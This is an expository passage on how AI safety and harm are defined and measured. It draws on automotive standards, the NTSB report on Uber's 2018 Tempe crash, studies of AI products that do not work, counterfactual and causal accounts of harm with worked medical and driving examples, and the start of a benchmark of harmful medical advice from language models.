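Car makers have separate standards for two ways a vehicle can become dangerous. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, such as a short circuit or a software bug. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", where people may be harmed even though nothing has broken.

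ISO 21448 attributes harm from a system that works as specified to functional insufficiencies. Either the specification left something out, such as temporary road markings that the designers of a lane-keeping system forgot about, or the technology can't perform well enough in some situation, such as when a camera can't pick out a grey lorry against a grey sky. An insufficiency causes harm only when the car meets a triggering condition, such as roadworks or a grey sky. The standard also covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee, for instance by a driver who relies on an assistance system and stops watching the road.

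Engineers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They deal with known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the car or restricting where it drives, and they test widely to find unknown ones, which are harder to deal with. Leveson similarly objects in her column that simulation can only confirm that engineers have handled the situations they thought of.

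Most errors of a learned model fall under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. For example, a detector can miss a pedestrian in heavy rain even though its chips and code are running without fault.

### What the test car detected in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.

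The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The road was dry and lit, and the speed limit was 45 mph (72 km/h). Investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car, and the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software then labelled her as follows:

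| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
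| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The wrong labels were errors in the ordinary sense, and no row contains the right one, "pedestrian". But they did so much damage because of how Uber had designed the rest of the software. Whenever a label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. Even without the right label, a few seconds of uninterrupted tracking would have shown something moving steadily across the road. The software also was not designed to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its human operators to watch for them.

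In ISO 21448's terms, the unstable labels look like a performance limitation, and the missing jaywalkers look like a gap in the specification.

### Braking and supervision

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software still planned to steer around the obstacle. At 1.2 seconds, it could no longer steer around it, and avoiding a collision would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had set the limit at 7 metres per second squared, roughly three quarters of what the car could achieve on that road.

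Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency manoeuvre, because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for nothing. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the human operator could take over, but no alert sounded. If the permitted braking could still prevent a crash after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe. In Tempe, this part of the system worked as designed, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

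The recorded speeds allow a rough calculation of how these settings affected the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the crash. Braking immediately at the permitted maximum would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, and under that limit the car would still have been doing about 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have achieved little. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and quadrupled the build-up limit. By the same calculation, the impact speed with both changes would have been about 23 mph.

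The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's software switched it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and because the brakes were not designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. This is the kind of interaction between working parts that Leveson describes. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the scenario on a test track with a dummy, a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

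Uber had turned off the car's factory emergency braking and limited its own, so it relied on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked back at the road about one second before impact. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

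Uber could have noticed the problem earlier. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The few checks they made over 11 months caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. About five months before the crash, Uber also reduced the number of people in each car from two to one so that it could run more cars.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Putting the operator first is a little misleading, because the same investigators explained why such lapses are predictable. People are very bad at monitoring automation and pay less attention the less often it fails, so a more reliable driving system could have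 made the operator less likely to catch a failure when one occurred.

The investigators did not expect a test vehicle to be free of perception errors. They concluded that the danger posed by its limitations depended on the other layers of protection around it. Khlaaf similarly complains that AI developers often add a "human in the loop" without saying what the person is supposed to do, and then treat this as a reason to skip other safety measures.

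### Systems that do not work at all

Correct functioning still matters. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that many AI products don't work, and that critics and policymakers too often assume they do. For instance, people can debate whether a hiring tool is fair without asking whether it predicts job performance at all.

They started from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, collected by journalists and others. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the product claimed to use AI or data and the reported harm came from a failure of the technology. They then sorted the failures into four groups:

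- Some tasks are impossible, such as inferring criminality from a face.
- Engineering failures include poor design, bad data and missing safety features.
- Some failures appear only after release, when conditions change or people use the system in unexpected ways.
- Communication failures include false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do.

The harms were often severe. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud, and one of them had to file for bankruptcy. In Britain, voice recognition software classified 58% of about 58,000 English language tests as invalid because of suspected cheating, and the government began cancelling visas without first checking how accurate the software was.

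Raji and colleagues chose cases in which a failure led to harm, so their collection can't show what share of all AI harm comes from failures. It does show that the problem is common and varied. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) takes a similar view of general-purpose models. It lists product functionality among the risks from malfunctions and warns that some problems may escape earlier tests and appear only in real use.

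Leveson and Raji disagree less than it seems. Raji and colleagues count a missing safeguard as a failure of function. Their examples include the Tempe crash and a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that people could switch off with a wave of the hand, sometimes by accident. Leveson would probably say that the car and the detector met their requirements and that the requirements were unsafe, but either description leads to the same repair.

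Accuracy matters more to safety when there are fewer safeguards between a system's output and harm. In Tempe, a wrong label could hurt someone only if neither the braking nor the supervision prevented the crash. When a state acts automatically on a system's fraud accusations, a false accusation is practically the harm itself, so the error rate is a good first measure of safety. Raji and colleagues are right that for such systems one should first ask whether the product works, because if it doesn't, it has no benefits to weigh against its risks.

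### Safety as the prevention of harm in general

A much broader definition would cover harm from a product whether or not the product works. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They defend this definition against two narrower views, one that limits the field to catastrophes from future systems and one that makes it a branch of safety engineering.

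They dispute the first by arguing that small and large harms often have the same source. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training text contained such material. They dispute the second by pointing to work that aims to prevent harm without engineering methods, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power, or proposals to license the largest models. They also think that traditional safety engineering has no counterpart to harms from autonomous AI agents. This is a fair objection to limiting the whole field to engineers' existing methods, but it doesn't affect Khlaaf's point that developers should analyse hazards whatever other research goes on.

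Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument that the broad definition would reduce harm most effectively is less convincing. They compare three imaginary research communities. In the one that adopts their definition, people choose projects purely by how much harm they expect each to prevent, while the other two first exclude some projects. This setup almost guarantees that the first community prevents the most harm. Real researchers don't know in advance how much harm a project will prevent, and a narrower field might make better use of its expertise.

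The definition also applies to research rather than products. A funder can use it to establish that work on biased loan decisions and work on bioterrorism both belong to AI safety, but Uber couldn't use it to determine whether its car was ready for a public road. Someone would first have to specify the hazards, the severity of each harm and the level of risk that people will tolerate, none of which the broad definition supplies.

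Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that the definition, though broad, leaves some things out. Questions about power and legitimacy, such as who may use AI to make decisions about other people, aren't only about harm. Some people value transparency for its own sake, even when an explanation wouldn't prevent any harm. Accountability is mainly about justice for people who have already been harmed. The definition also excludes work on how AI could make life better, for example through new forms of political representation. AI safety research usually assumes that some outcome is harmful and that people can measure it, so work that questions those assumptions often falls outside the field.

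One of Raji and colleagues' cases involves both kinds of problem. Idaho used a formula to limit the assistance it paid to people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, and some of them suddenly lost much of their allowance. When the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group, asked how the state calculated the allowances, the state said this was a trade secret. A lawsuit forced the state to release the formula, and it turned out that the developers had thrown out two thirds of their records because of errors and nonsensical data. Better data might have prevented the wrongful cuts, but the recipients would still have had no way to find out why the state paid them what it did.

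## When does a learned system count as having caused harm?

Whether people define safety by severity, by hazards or by the prevention of harm, they assume that someone can tell when a system has harmed a person, which is often difficult. Suppose a screening model classifies a scan as clear, and the patient later dies of a tumour that was visible on it. Her family may blame the model, but a doctor might have missed the same tumour, and an operation might not have saved her.

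### Better off without it

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) call the counterfactual comparative account the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off.

Under this definition, a correct output can be harmful. An app that correctly finds the shortest route harms a driver who follows it onto a flooded road, because he would have been better off without the directions. A phone that labels a cat "dog" makes an error but harms nobody, because the cat's owner would have been no better off without the label.

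*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) assumes that correct predictions cause no harm, meaning that a person always does better after a correct prediction than after a wrong one. It also gives a test of this assumption. Researchers who have tried two models look at the people for whom only one model was right. If those people did better on average under the model that was wrong, the assumption is false. This could happen if a model correctly detected tumours that grow too slowly to cause symptoms, and patients then had unnecessary operations.

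The words "without it" could refer to several baselines. Without the app's directions, the driver might have had no directions, a rival app with the same map, or the same app with a flood warning. The app may have harmed him compared with one of these baselines but not another.

### Damage that would have happened anyway

One of the two main objections to the counterfactual comparative account is pre-emption, where one event does damage that another would have done a moment later. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him.

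Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a similar case with a military drone. Two camps are close together, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone's software cannot tell which camp is which, and it bombs the refugees. They would have died anyway, so under the counterfactual account the drone did them no harm, which few people would accept.

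Some philosophers respond by changing the baseline. Daniel Immerman proposes comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing to the victim, a proposal that *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025) criticises. This helps when the agent's own alternative was worse. Johansson and Risberg discuss such a case in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, in which the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes and would otherwise have sprayed both. Batman is worse off than if he had been left alone. But Immerman doesn't commit to a specific meaning of "nothing". The meaning matters for a screening model because, if the model had done nothing, a doctor might have read the scan, or nobody might have.

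Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, uses a historical baseline instead, so that an event harms people if it makes them worse off than they were before. Johansson and Risberg object with the case of a mother who gives her son a drug that stops him recovering from a long illness. He is no worse off than before, but she has plainly harmed him. Zhou defends the historical baseline against objections, but it fits medicine awkwardly because most patients are already ill when treatment begins.

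### Harming and failing to benefit

The other main objection is that the counterfactual account treats a failure to help as harm. In the standard example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman harmed him by keeping them.

Learned systems fail to help people all the time. Software that sorts holiday photos could perhaps also detect suspicious moles. If it doesn't, someone may die of a melanoma that the extra feature would have caught, but it would be odd to say that the photo app harmed them. A dermatology app that missed the same mole is a different matter, because people use it to look for melanomas.

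Justin Klocksiem, who defends the counterfactual account, separates facts about there being harm from facts about someone having done harm. On this view, Robin might suffer a harm that Batman did not do. *Doing Harm*, by Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, raises three sets of problems for this answer. The account still has other defenders, including Hanna, who defends it against both objections in *Harm*.

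### A causal model and a default action

Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual account and make it precise enough to calculate. They begin with a causal model, which has an equation for each relevant variable. The equation gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out, such as a patient's genes.

To find out what would have happened to a patient under another treatment, an analyst infers the patient's likely noise terms from what did happen. The analyst then keeps those terms, changes the treatment and recalculates the outcome.

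This procedure avoids a problem that the simple counterfactual account of harm has with very accurate models. Johansson and Risberg imagine an almost omniscient being who believes that Robin is in pain, and whose belief is caused by that pain. If the being had not believed this, Robin would not have been in pain, so that account implies that the belief harms him. Similarly, if a nearly perfect detector had not reported a tumour, there would probably have been none. In a causal model, the analyst changes the report without changing whether the tumour is there.

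Next, the analyst chooses a default action as the baseline. When measuring the harm a medicine does, the default might be giving a placebo. For harm from negligent treatment, it might be standard clinical practice. The default also determines whether Alice harms Bob by keeping the golf clubs. Alice has no duty to give Bob golf clubs, so the default is that she keeps them, and doing so does no harm. If she works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands them over, and keeping them harms him.

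The harm of an action $a$ in circumstances $x$ with outcome $y$ is then

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the default action, $y^*$ is an outcome it might have produced, and the utility $U$ measures how good an outcome is for the person. Harm is the average, weighted by probability, of how much better each $y^*$ would have been than the actual outcome. Outcomes that would have been worse count as zero, so they never offset the better ones. The formula for benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped.

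To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues calculate the direct harm of an action, which leaves out its effects through other people's behaviour. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs just before Eve would have. The analyst imagines that Alice doesn't steal them and that Eve still steals nothing, as actually happened. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

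Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an unpredictable allergic reaction.

Both treatments give 80% survival. Under treatment 1, 60% are cured and half of the remaining 40% recover on their own. To find out who dies, Richens and colleagues suppose that three independent traits determine a patient's fate: half of patients can survive the disease untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. For 1,000 patients, this gives:

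| | 500 who would survive untreated | 500 who would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 500 live, none die | 300 live, 200 die |
| Treatment 2 | 400 live, 100 die | 400 live, 100 die |

Let survival have a utility of 1 and death 0, with no treatment as the default. A patient who dies after treatment 1 would certainly have died without it, so the expected harm of treatment 1 is 0. After treatment 2, 20% of patients die, and each of them would have had a 50% chance of surviving without it, so its expected harm is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$.

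The expected benefits are 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which here is 0.3 for both. A system that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

To build in this preference, they subtract the harm from the utility, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ that they call harm aversion:

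$$V(a,x,y)=U(a,x,y)-\lambda\,h(a,x,y)$$

The harm-penalised utility averages 0.8 for treatment 1 and $0.8-0.1\lambda$ for treatment 2, so treatment 1 scores higher for any positive $\lambda$.

However, harm aversion can lead to more deaths. If an improved treatment 2 cured 90% of patients and killed 10%, its expected harm would be 0.05 and its harm-penalised utility would be $0.9-0.05\lambda$. A system with $\lambda$ above 2 would still choose treatment 1. Out of every 1,000 patients, 200 would then die instead of 100, but the system would avoid killing 50 people who would have lived untreated. Some doctors might defend this choice, but only on moral grounds.

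### Why outcomes alone are not enough

The figure of 0.1 cannot be calculated from a trial's survival rates alone. Those rates show that half of untreated patients survive and that 80% survive with either treatment. They are compatible with an expected harm anywhere from 0, if everyone who dies after treatment would have died anyway, to 0.2, if everyone who dies after treatment would otherwise have lived. This range is the same for both treatments, so telling their expected harms apart requires knowing how the treatments work.

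Richens and colleagues call an objective "factual" if it depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as the objectives of all standard machine learning algorithms do. They prove that for any such objective, under mild conditions, the world could change in a way that makes the system choose needlessly harmful actions, even after retraining. An action is needlessly harmful if some alternative has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. The proof doesn't establish how likely such a change is, so a developer can't use it to judge how risky a particular product is.

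Their example of an AI investment assistant shows how caution about risk differs from caution about harm. Alice has invested $80 and can expect a return of $100, give or take about $100. The assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, so a loss of $100 would become a loss of $2,000. One that penalises variation never makes the clever trade, and above a certain level of caution it cancels the investment, although this lowers her expected return. An assistant that penalises harm makes the clever trade if $\lambda$ is about 12 or more. Below that, it multiplies by 20, like the assistant that maximises the expected return.

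### A lower dose of an antipsychotic

Richens and colleagues also applied their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to data from several randomised trials. The model predicts how much a daily dose reduces the severity of a patient's symptoms. The default was a dose of zero.

The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the most effective dose, small improvements in symptoms came with large increases in harm. A somewhat lower dose halved the expected harm and reduced the average benefit by only 0.2%, and an even lower dose cut the harm by 90% and the benefit by 2%.

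These are calculations from a model, and no patient received a different dose. Utility was the reduction in symptoms, so "harm" means that a patient's symptoms improved less than they would have with no drug, and does not count side effects. The result also depends on the model's assumptions about how the same patient would respond to two different doses, which cannot be observed directly in any trial.

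### Actual causes and a default utility

A talk by Richens prompted Beckers and colleagues to study harm. Their definition, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, uses a more elaborate test for causes than Richens's does, and its baseline is a level of welfare rather than an action.

The simple test for a cause is whether the outcome would have been different without it. Beckers and colleagues use Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation, which lets the analyst hold some other facts as they actually were while changing the supposed cause. In Batman's case, the cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If the analyst holds this fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. By the same reasoning, the drone strike caused the refugees' deaths, since the rebels did not in fact kill them.

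The baseline is a default utility, meaning a level of welfare that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it meets the first two of these conditions, and strictly harms them if it also meets the third:

- H1: The outcome is worse for the person than the default utility.
- H2: The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
- H3: If the alternative had happened, with nothing else held fixed, the person would have been at least as well off.

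Under H1, Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, because Robin had no reason to expect them. If Batman were a professional golfer who bought Robin, his caddy, new clubs every season, the default would be higher and keeping the clubs would harm Robin. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tips. A customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who usually gets one and depends on it, but not a waiter in a European country where tips aren't expected.

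H2 is necessary because the default is sometimes unattainable. Suppose a successful operation gives a patient only temporary relief from an incurable disease. She is worse off than a healthy person, but the surgeon did not harm her, because no alternative would have led to a better outcome.

### The car that hits the fence

Beckers and colleagues apply their definition to a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. The designers have assumed that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over, but the crash is only 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is hurt. If the car had done nothing, both drivers would have been hurt much worse. Bob says that with a warning he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back, and nobody would have been hurt.

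Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the other car. The default utility is 1. Suppose first that the manufacturer has given the car only two options in this situation, hitting the fence or doing nothing.

H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. For H2, the analyst holds fixed that Bob's car did not hit the stationary one. Bob would then have been unhurt if his car had not steered into the fence, so steering into it caused his injury. H3 fails because, without holding that fixed, Bob would have ended up at 0 if the car had done nothing. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

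Bob's complaint adds a third option, alerting the driver. If he is right about his driving, his utility would have been 1 had the car alerted him. All three conditions now hold, and the car strictly harmed him.

The method of Richens and colleagues leads to the same disagreement. If the default is to do nothing, the total harm is zero and the car benefited Bob by 0.5. If the default is to alert him, the car harmed him by 0.5.

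Beckers and colleagues want both parties to be able to state exactly what they disagree about, which is whether an alert belongs in the model, but they don't try to say who is right. There is a case for including the alert, because the manufacturer decided which options the car would have and shouldn't be able to escape a finding of strict harm by giving it fewer. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software waited for a second without sounding an alert, so an analysis limited to braking and steering would have missed a possible safeguard.

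### Objections from both sides

Beckers and colleagues object that under the method of Richens and colleagues, the default action can never do harm. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, if only by accident. But following the guidelines is the obvious default, and the doctor did that, so there is no alternative outcome to compare with and the measured harm is zero.

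In an appendix, Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is only a point of comparison. Its harm is zero because an action isn't worse than itself, and they don't claim that the default is harmless or morally right. People who ask whether the drug harmed the allergic patient want to know what the drug did to her, so the sensible baseline is no treatment, and the harm measured against it is above zero.

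This reply works for the allergic patient, but the analyst has to choose the baseline by interpreting the question. Beckers and colleagues make a similar complaint about direct harm, where the analyst can adjust the result by choosing which effects to leave out. Richens and colleagues accept that the analyst has a choice. They describe a thief who takes $1 from Bob and thereby stops another thief from taking $2, and a woman who shoots Bob so that he doesn't die under torture. The two cases have the same causal model, but most people think that the thief harmed Bob and the woman did not. Richens and colleagues therefore argue that no single formula can give both answers.

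In return, Richens and colleagues argue that Beckers and colleagues find harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy snipers watch. The first sniper will shoot the soldier if his officer tries to rescue him, and the second will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The definition of actual causation allows an analyst to hold fixed that the first sniper did not shoot. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer's inaction counts as harming the soldier, even though nothing the officer could have done would have saved him.

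A second objection is that H2 allows a comparison with any alternative. In the two-treatment example, 160 out of 1,000 patients die after treatment 1 but would have lived with treatment 2. If survival is the default, treatment 1 harmed these patients under H1 and H2, although it never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment. Doctors would normally say treatment 1 was less effective for them, not that it harmed them.

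Checking for actual causes can also be impractical, because it means trying combinations of facts to hold fixed, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of variables. Beckers and colleagues expect real cases to need only a few variables with a few values each. Richens and colleagues answer that even their simple drug model has a continuous range of doses. Both may be right about different tasks. An investigator of one crash can work with a few variables, while a system that chooses doses for thousands of patients needs a formula it can calculate quickly.

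### The missed tumour

Beckers and colleagues also describe a hospital whose AI system examines brain scans and decides whether to recommend surgery. The system is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The patient's family and the hospital agree that a human would probably have found the tumour. The family says the system harmed the patient. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so one should compare the outcome only with what could have happened under that policy.

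Some invented numbers show how much depends on the baseline. Take 1,000 patients with operable tumours, and suppose that patients live if someone finds the tumour and die if not. The system misses 50 tumours and doctors would miss 100, including 10 that the system also misses. If the hospital relies on the system alone, the results are as follows:

| Baseline | Patients the system harms | Patients the system benefits |
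|---|---|---|
| A doctor reads every scan | 40 | 90 |
| Nobody reads the scans | 0 | 950 |
| A doctor and the system both read every scan | 40 | 0 |
| Every report is correct | 50 | 0 |
| The hospital follows its policy of using the system | 0 | 0 |

If doctors are the default, Richens and colleagues' formula gives a harm of 0.8 for a patient who died after a wrong report, because doctors would have found 40 of the 50 missed tumours. If other doctors then review the old scan and establish whether a colleague would have seen the tumour, the figure becomes 1 if so and 0 if not.

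Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the family would set the default utility at survival with treatment. The patient's death is below that level and a correct report would have prevented it, so the system strictly harmed the patient. This applies to all 50 patients, including the 10 whose tumours doctors would also have missed. The hospital would set the default at whatever its policy delivers for a patient with that scan. The death is then no worse than the default, so H1 fails and the system did not harm the patient.

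The hospital has a good reason to use the system, since 50 fewer patients die than with doctors alone. But the hospital's baseline is a poor one for judging whether an individual was harmed, because under it no error by a system the hospital had adopted could count as harm. The hospital would be more convincing if it accepted that the system harmed the patient and argued that the policy was justified, as the car's manufacturer can. That argument is weaker if the hospital could have afforded to have doctors read the scans as well.

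*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) partly supports the hospital. It argues that one can't simply equate the harm in "first, do no harm" with counterfactual harm. If the principle requires a due standard of care, and medicine accepts several treatments as about equally good, a doctor may choose any of them, even though some patients would have done better with another. This argument concerns what doctors owe their patients, and courts have their own tests for that duty. Even if it is right, 40 patients would have lived if doctors had read their scans.

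The conclusion would be different in a clinic where no doctor can read brain scans. Without the system, nobody would have looked for the tumour, so missing it would only fail to benefit the patient. But if she was persuaded by the words "no tumour found" to cancel an appointment at a larger hospital, the system harmed her, because she would have been better off with no report.

### Harm to individuals and harm on average

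The hospital's argument relies on average results, and some statisticians think averages are the right basis for judging harm. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) defines "interventionist harm" as a lower average utility than under the existing standard of care. Researchers can measure interventionist harm in an ordinary randomised trial because, unlike counterfactual harm, it doesn't depend on what would have happened to the same patient under two treatments.

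Sawant and Stensrud also argue that minimising counterfactual harm can lead doctors in a circle. They invent trial results for three ways of treating latent tuberculosis and score the outcomes from 1, for death, to 6, for a cure without side effects:

| | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) |
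| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover, without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a treatment helps at least as many patients as it harms would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But at least two thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The average score is 3.5 for all three options, so no switch between them causes interventionist harm.

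The ranking goes in a circle because the doctor counts how many patients do worse, ignores by how much, and changes the baseline at every step. Richens and colleagues weight each harm by its size. If they also keep the same default throughout, every treatment gets a single score and the ranking can't be circular. Developers could still run into this problem if they compare each new version of a model only with the previous one. Two updates in a row could each help more users than they hurt and still leave most users worse off than with the original.

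Averages have the opposite weakness and can hide harm to a minority. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an action with the better average outcome can still harm a large proportion of people if its effects vary enough between people. In the two-treatment example, the average survival rates are equal, so treatment 2 does no interventionist harm, even though out of every 1,000 people it kills 100 who would otherwise have lived.

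Better data can sometimes make harm detectable. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) describes interventionist harm as harm that researchers can detect in any group of patients who share a relevant feature. If doctors had a test for the allergy, they could detect the harm by comparing average survival among allergic patients, since none survive with treatment 2 and half survive untreated. Without such a test, trial data can't establish that treatment 2 harmed anyone, and the figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that the allergy is independent of the ability to survive the disease.

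An AI agent that tries to avoid harm on its own can only rely on its internal model of cause and effect. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) accordingly defines the harm an agent expects from a decision in terms of that model. If the model is wrong, the agent can cause harm it did not expect.

### Should people stop using the word "harm"?

Bradley concluded in 2012 that philosophers should abandon the concept of harm, which he called "a Frankensteinian jumble", and replace it with less problematic ones. He argued mainly that every existing definition fails on some clear case. He also suspected that people are more willing to call an act harmful if they already think it is wrong, which would explain why their judgements are so hard to fit into a theory.

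Johansson and Risberg reply that the failure of existing definitions doesn't show that the concept of harm is a jumble. If moral disapproval distorts some judgements about harm, a good theory can disregard those judgements. They propose that to harm people is simply to affect their well-being adversely, and they leave "adversely affect" undefined. This handles many of the puzzle cases, since the Joker's tear gas obviously affects Batman adversely. They concede that their definition is in some sense less informative than its rivals. It also wouldn't settle the disagreement between the family and the hospital about whether the system's report or only the tumour adversely affected the patient.

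More recent replies also defend the concept of harm. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) examines several arguments for scepticism, including the claims that the concept is defective and that harm has no moral significance, and finds none convincing. But there is still no agreed definition, and Zhou reports significant disagreements about what counts as harm in a 2026 survey of the concept.

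Another dispute is about whether a baseline is always necessary. The philosopher Alastair Norcross holds that the only fundamental facts about harm are comparisons, for example that one act leaves a person worse off than a particular alternative would have. On this view, the rows of the hospital's table are the only fundamental facts, and none can be singled out as showing the "real" harm. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, objects that people trying to avoid harming others and courts awarding damages need a definite answer about whether a particular act harmed a particular person. He adds that if the baseline can change with the conversation, someone could say that he truthfully called an act harmful yesterday even though it was not harmful. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, agrees that his view has some strange implications but says we should expect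 them from a radically different approach.

Norcross's view works for a developer comparing two models, because the developer can report the results against several baselines without using the word "harm". It is less useful to the hospital and the family, because whoever decides whether to pay compensation must still choose one baseline and justify it.

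## How are harmful errors separated from harmless ones in testing?

Testers usually have to judge thousands of outputs before anyone acts on them, so they separate harmful errors from harmless ones by asking what would probably happen if someone did. In medicine, experienced clinicians make this judgement. In driving, engineers can often calculate the answer from speeds and distances.

### Medical advice from language models

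*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tested how often language models give advice that could hurt a patient if a doctor followed it. One in five American doctors routinely asks such models for a second opinion. The first version covered 31 models, and a 2026 revision covers newer ones and adds an experiment with practising doctors.

The researchers started with 4,356 written consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor asks a specialist about a patient. Three physicians sampled these and picked 149 questions that were detailed and clinically important enough to use. They changed details such as exact ages and laboratory values so that nobody could identify the patients. A case entered the test only if every specialist who reviewed it approved both the case and the recommended answer. The final set has 100 cases, 10 from each of 10 specialties.

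Next, the researchers needed a list of things a model might advise. They had eight language models suggest both good and bad actions for each case, and merged 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct options, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each option from 1 to 9:

| Rating | Judgement | What counts as an error | Severity |
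|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8 or 9 | The doctor should do this | Leaving it out | Mild, moderate or severe |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Nothing | None |
| 3, 2 or 1 | The doctor should not do this | Recommending it | Mild, moderate or severe |

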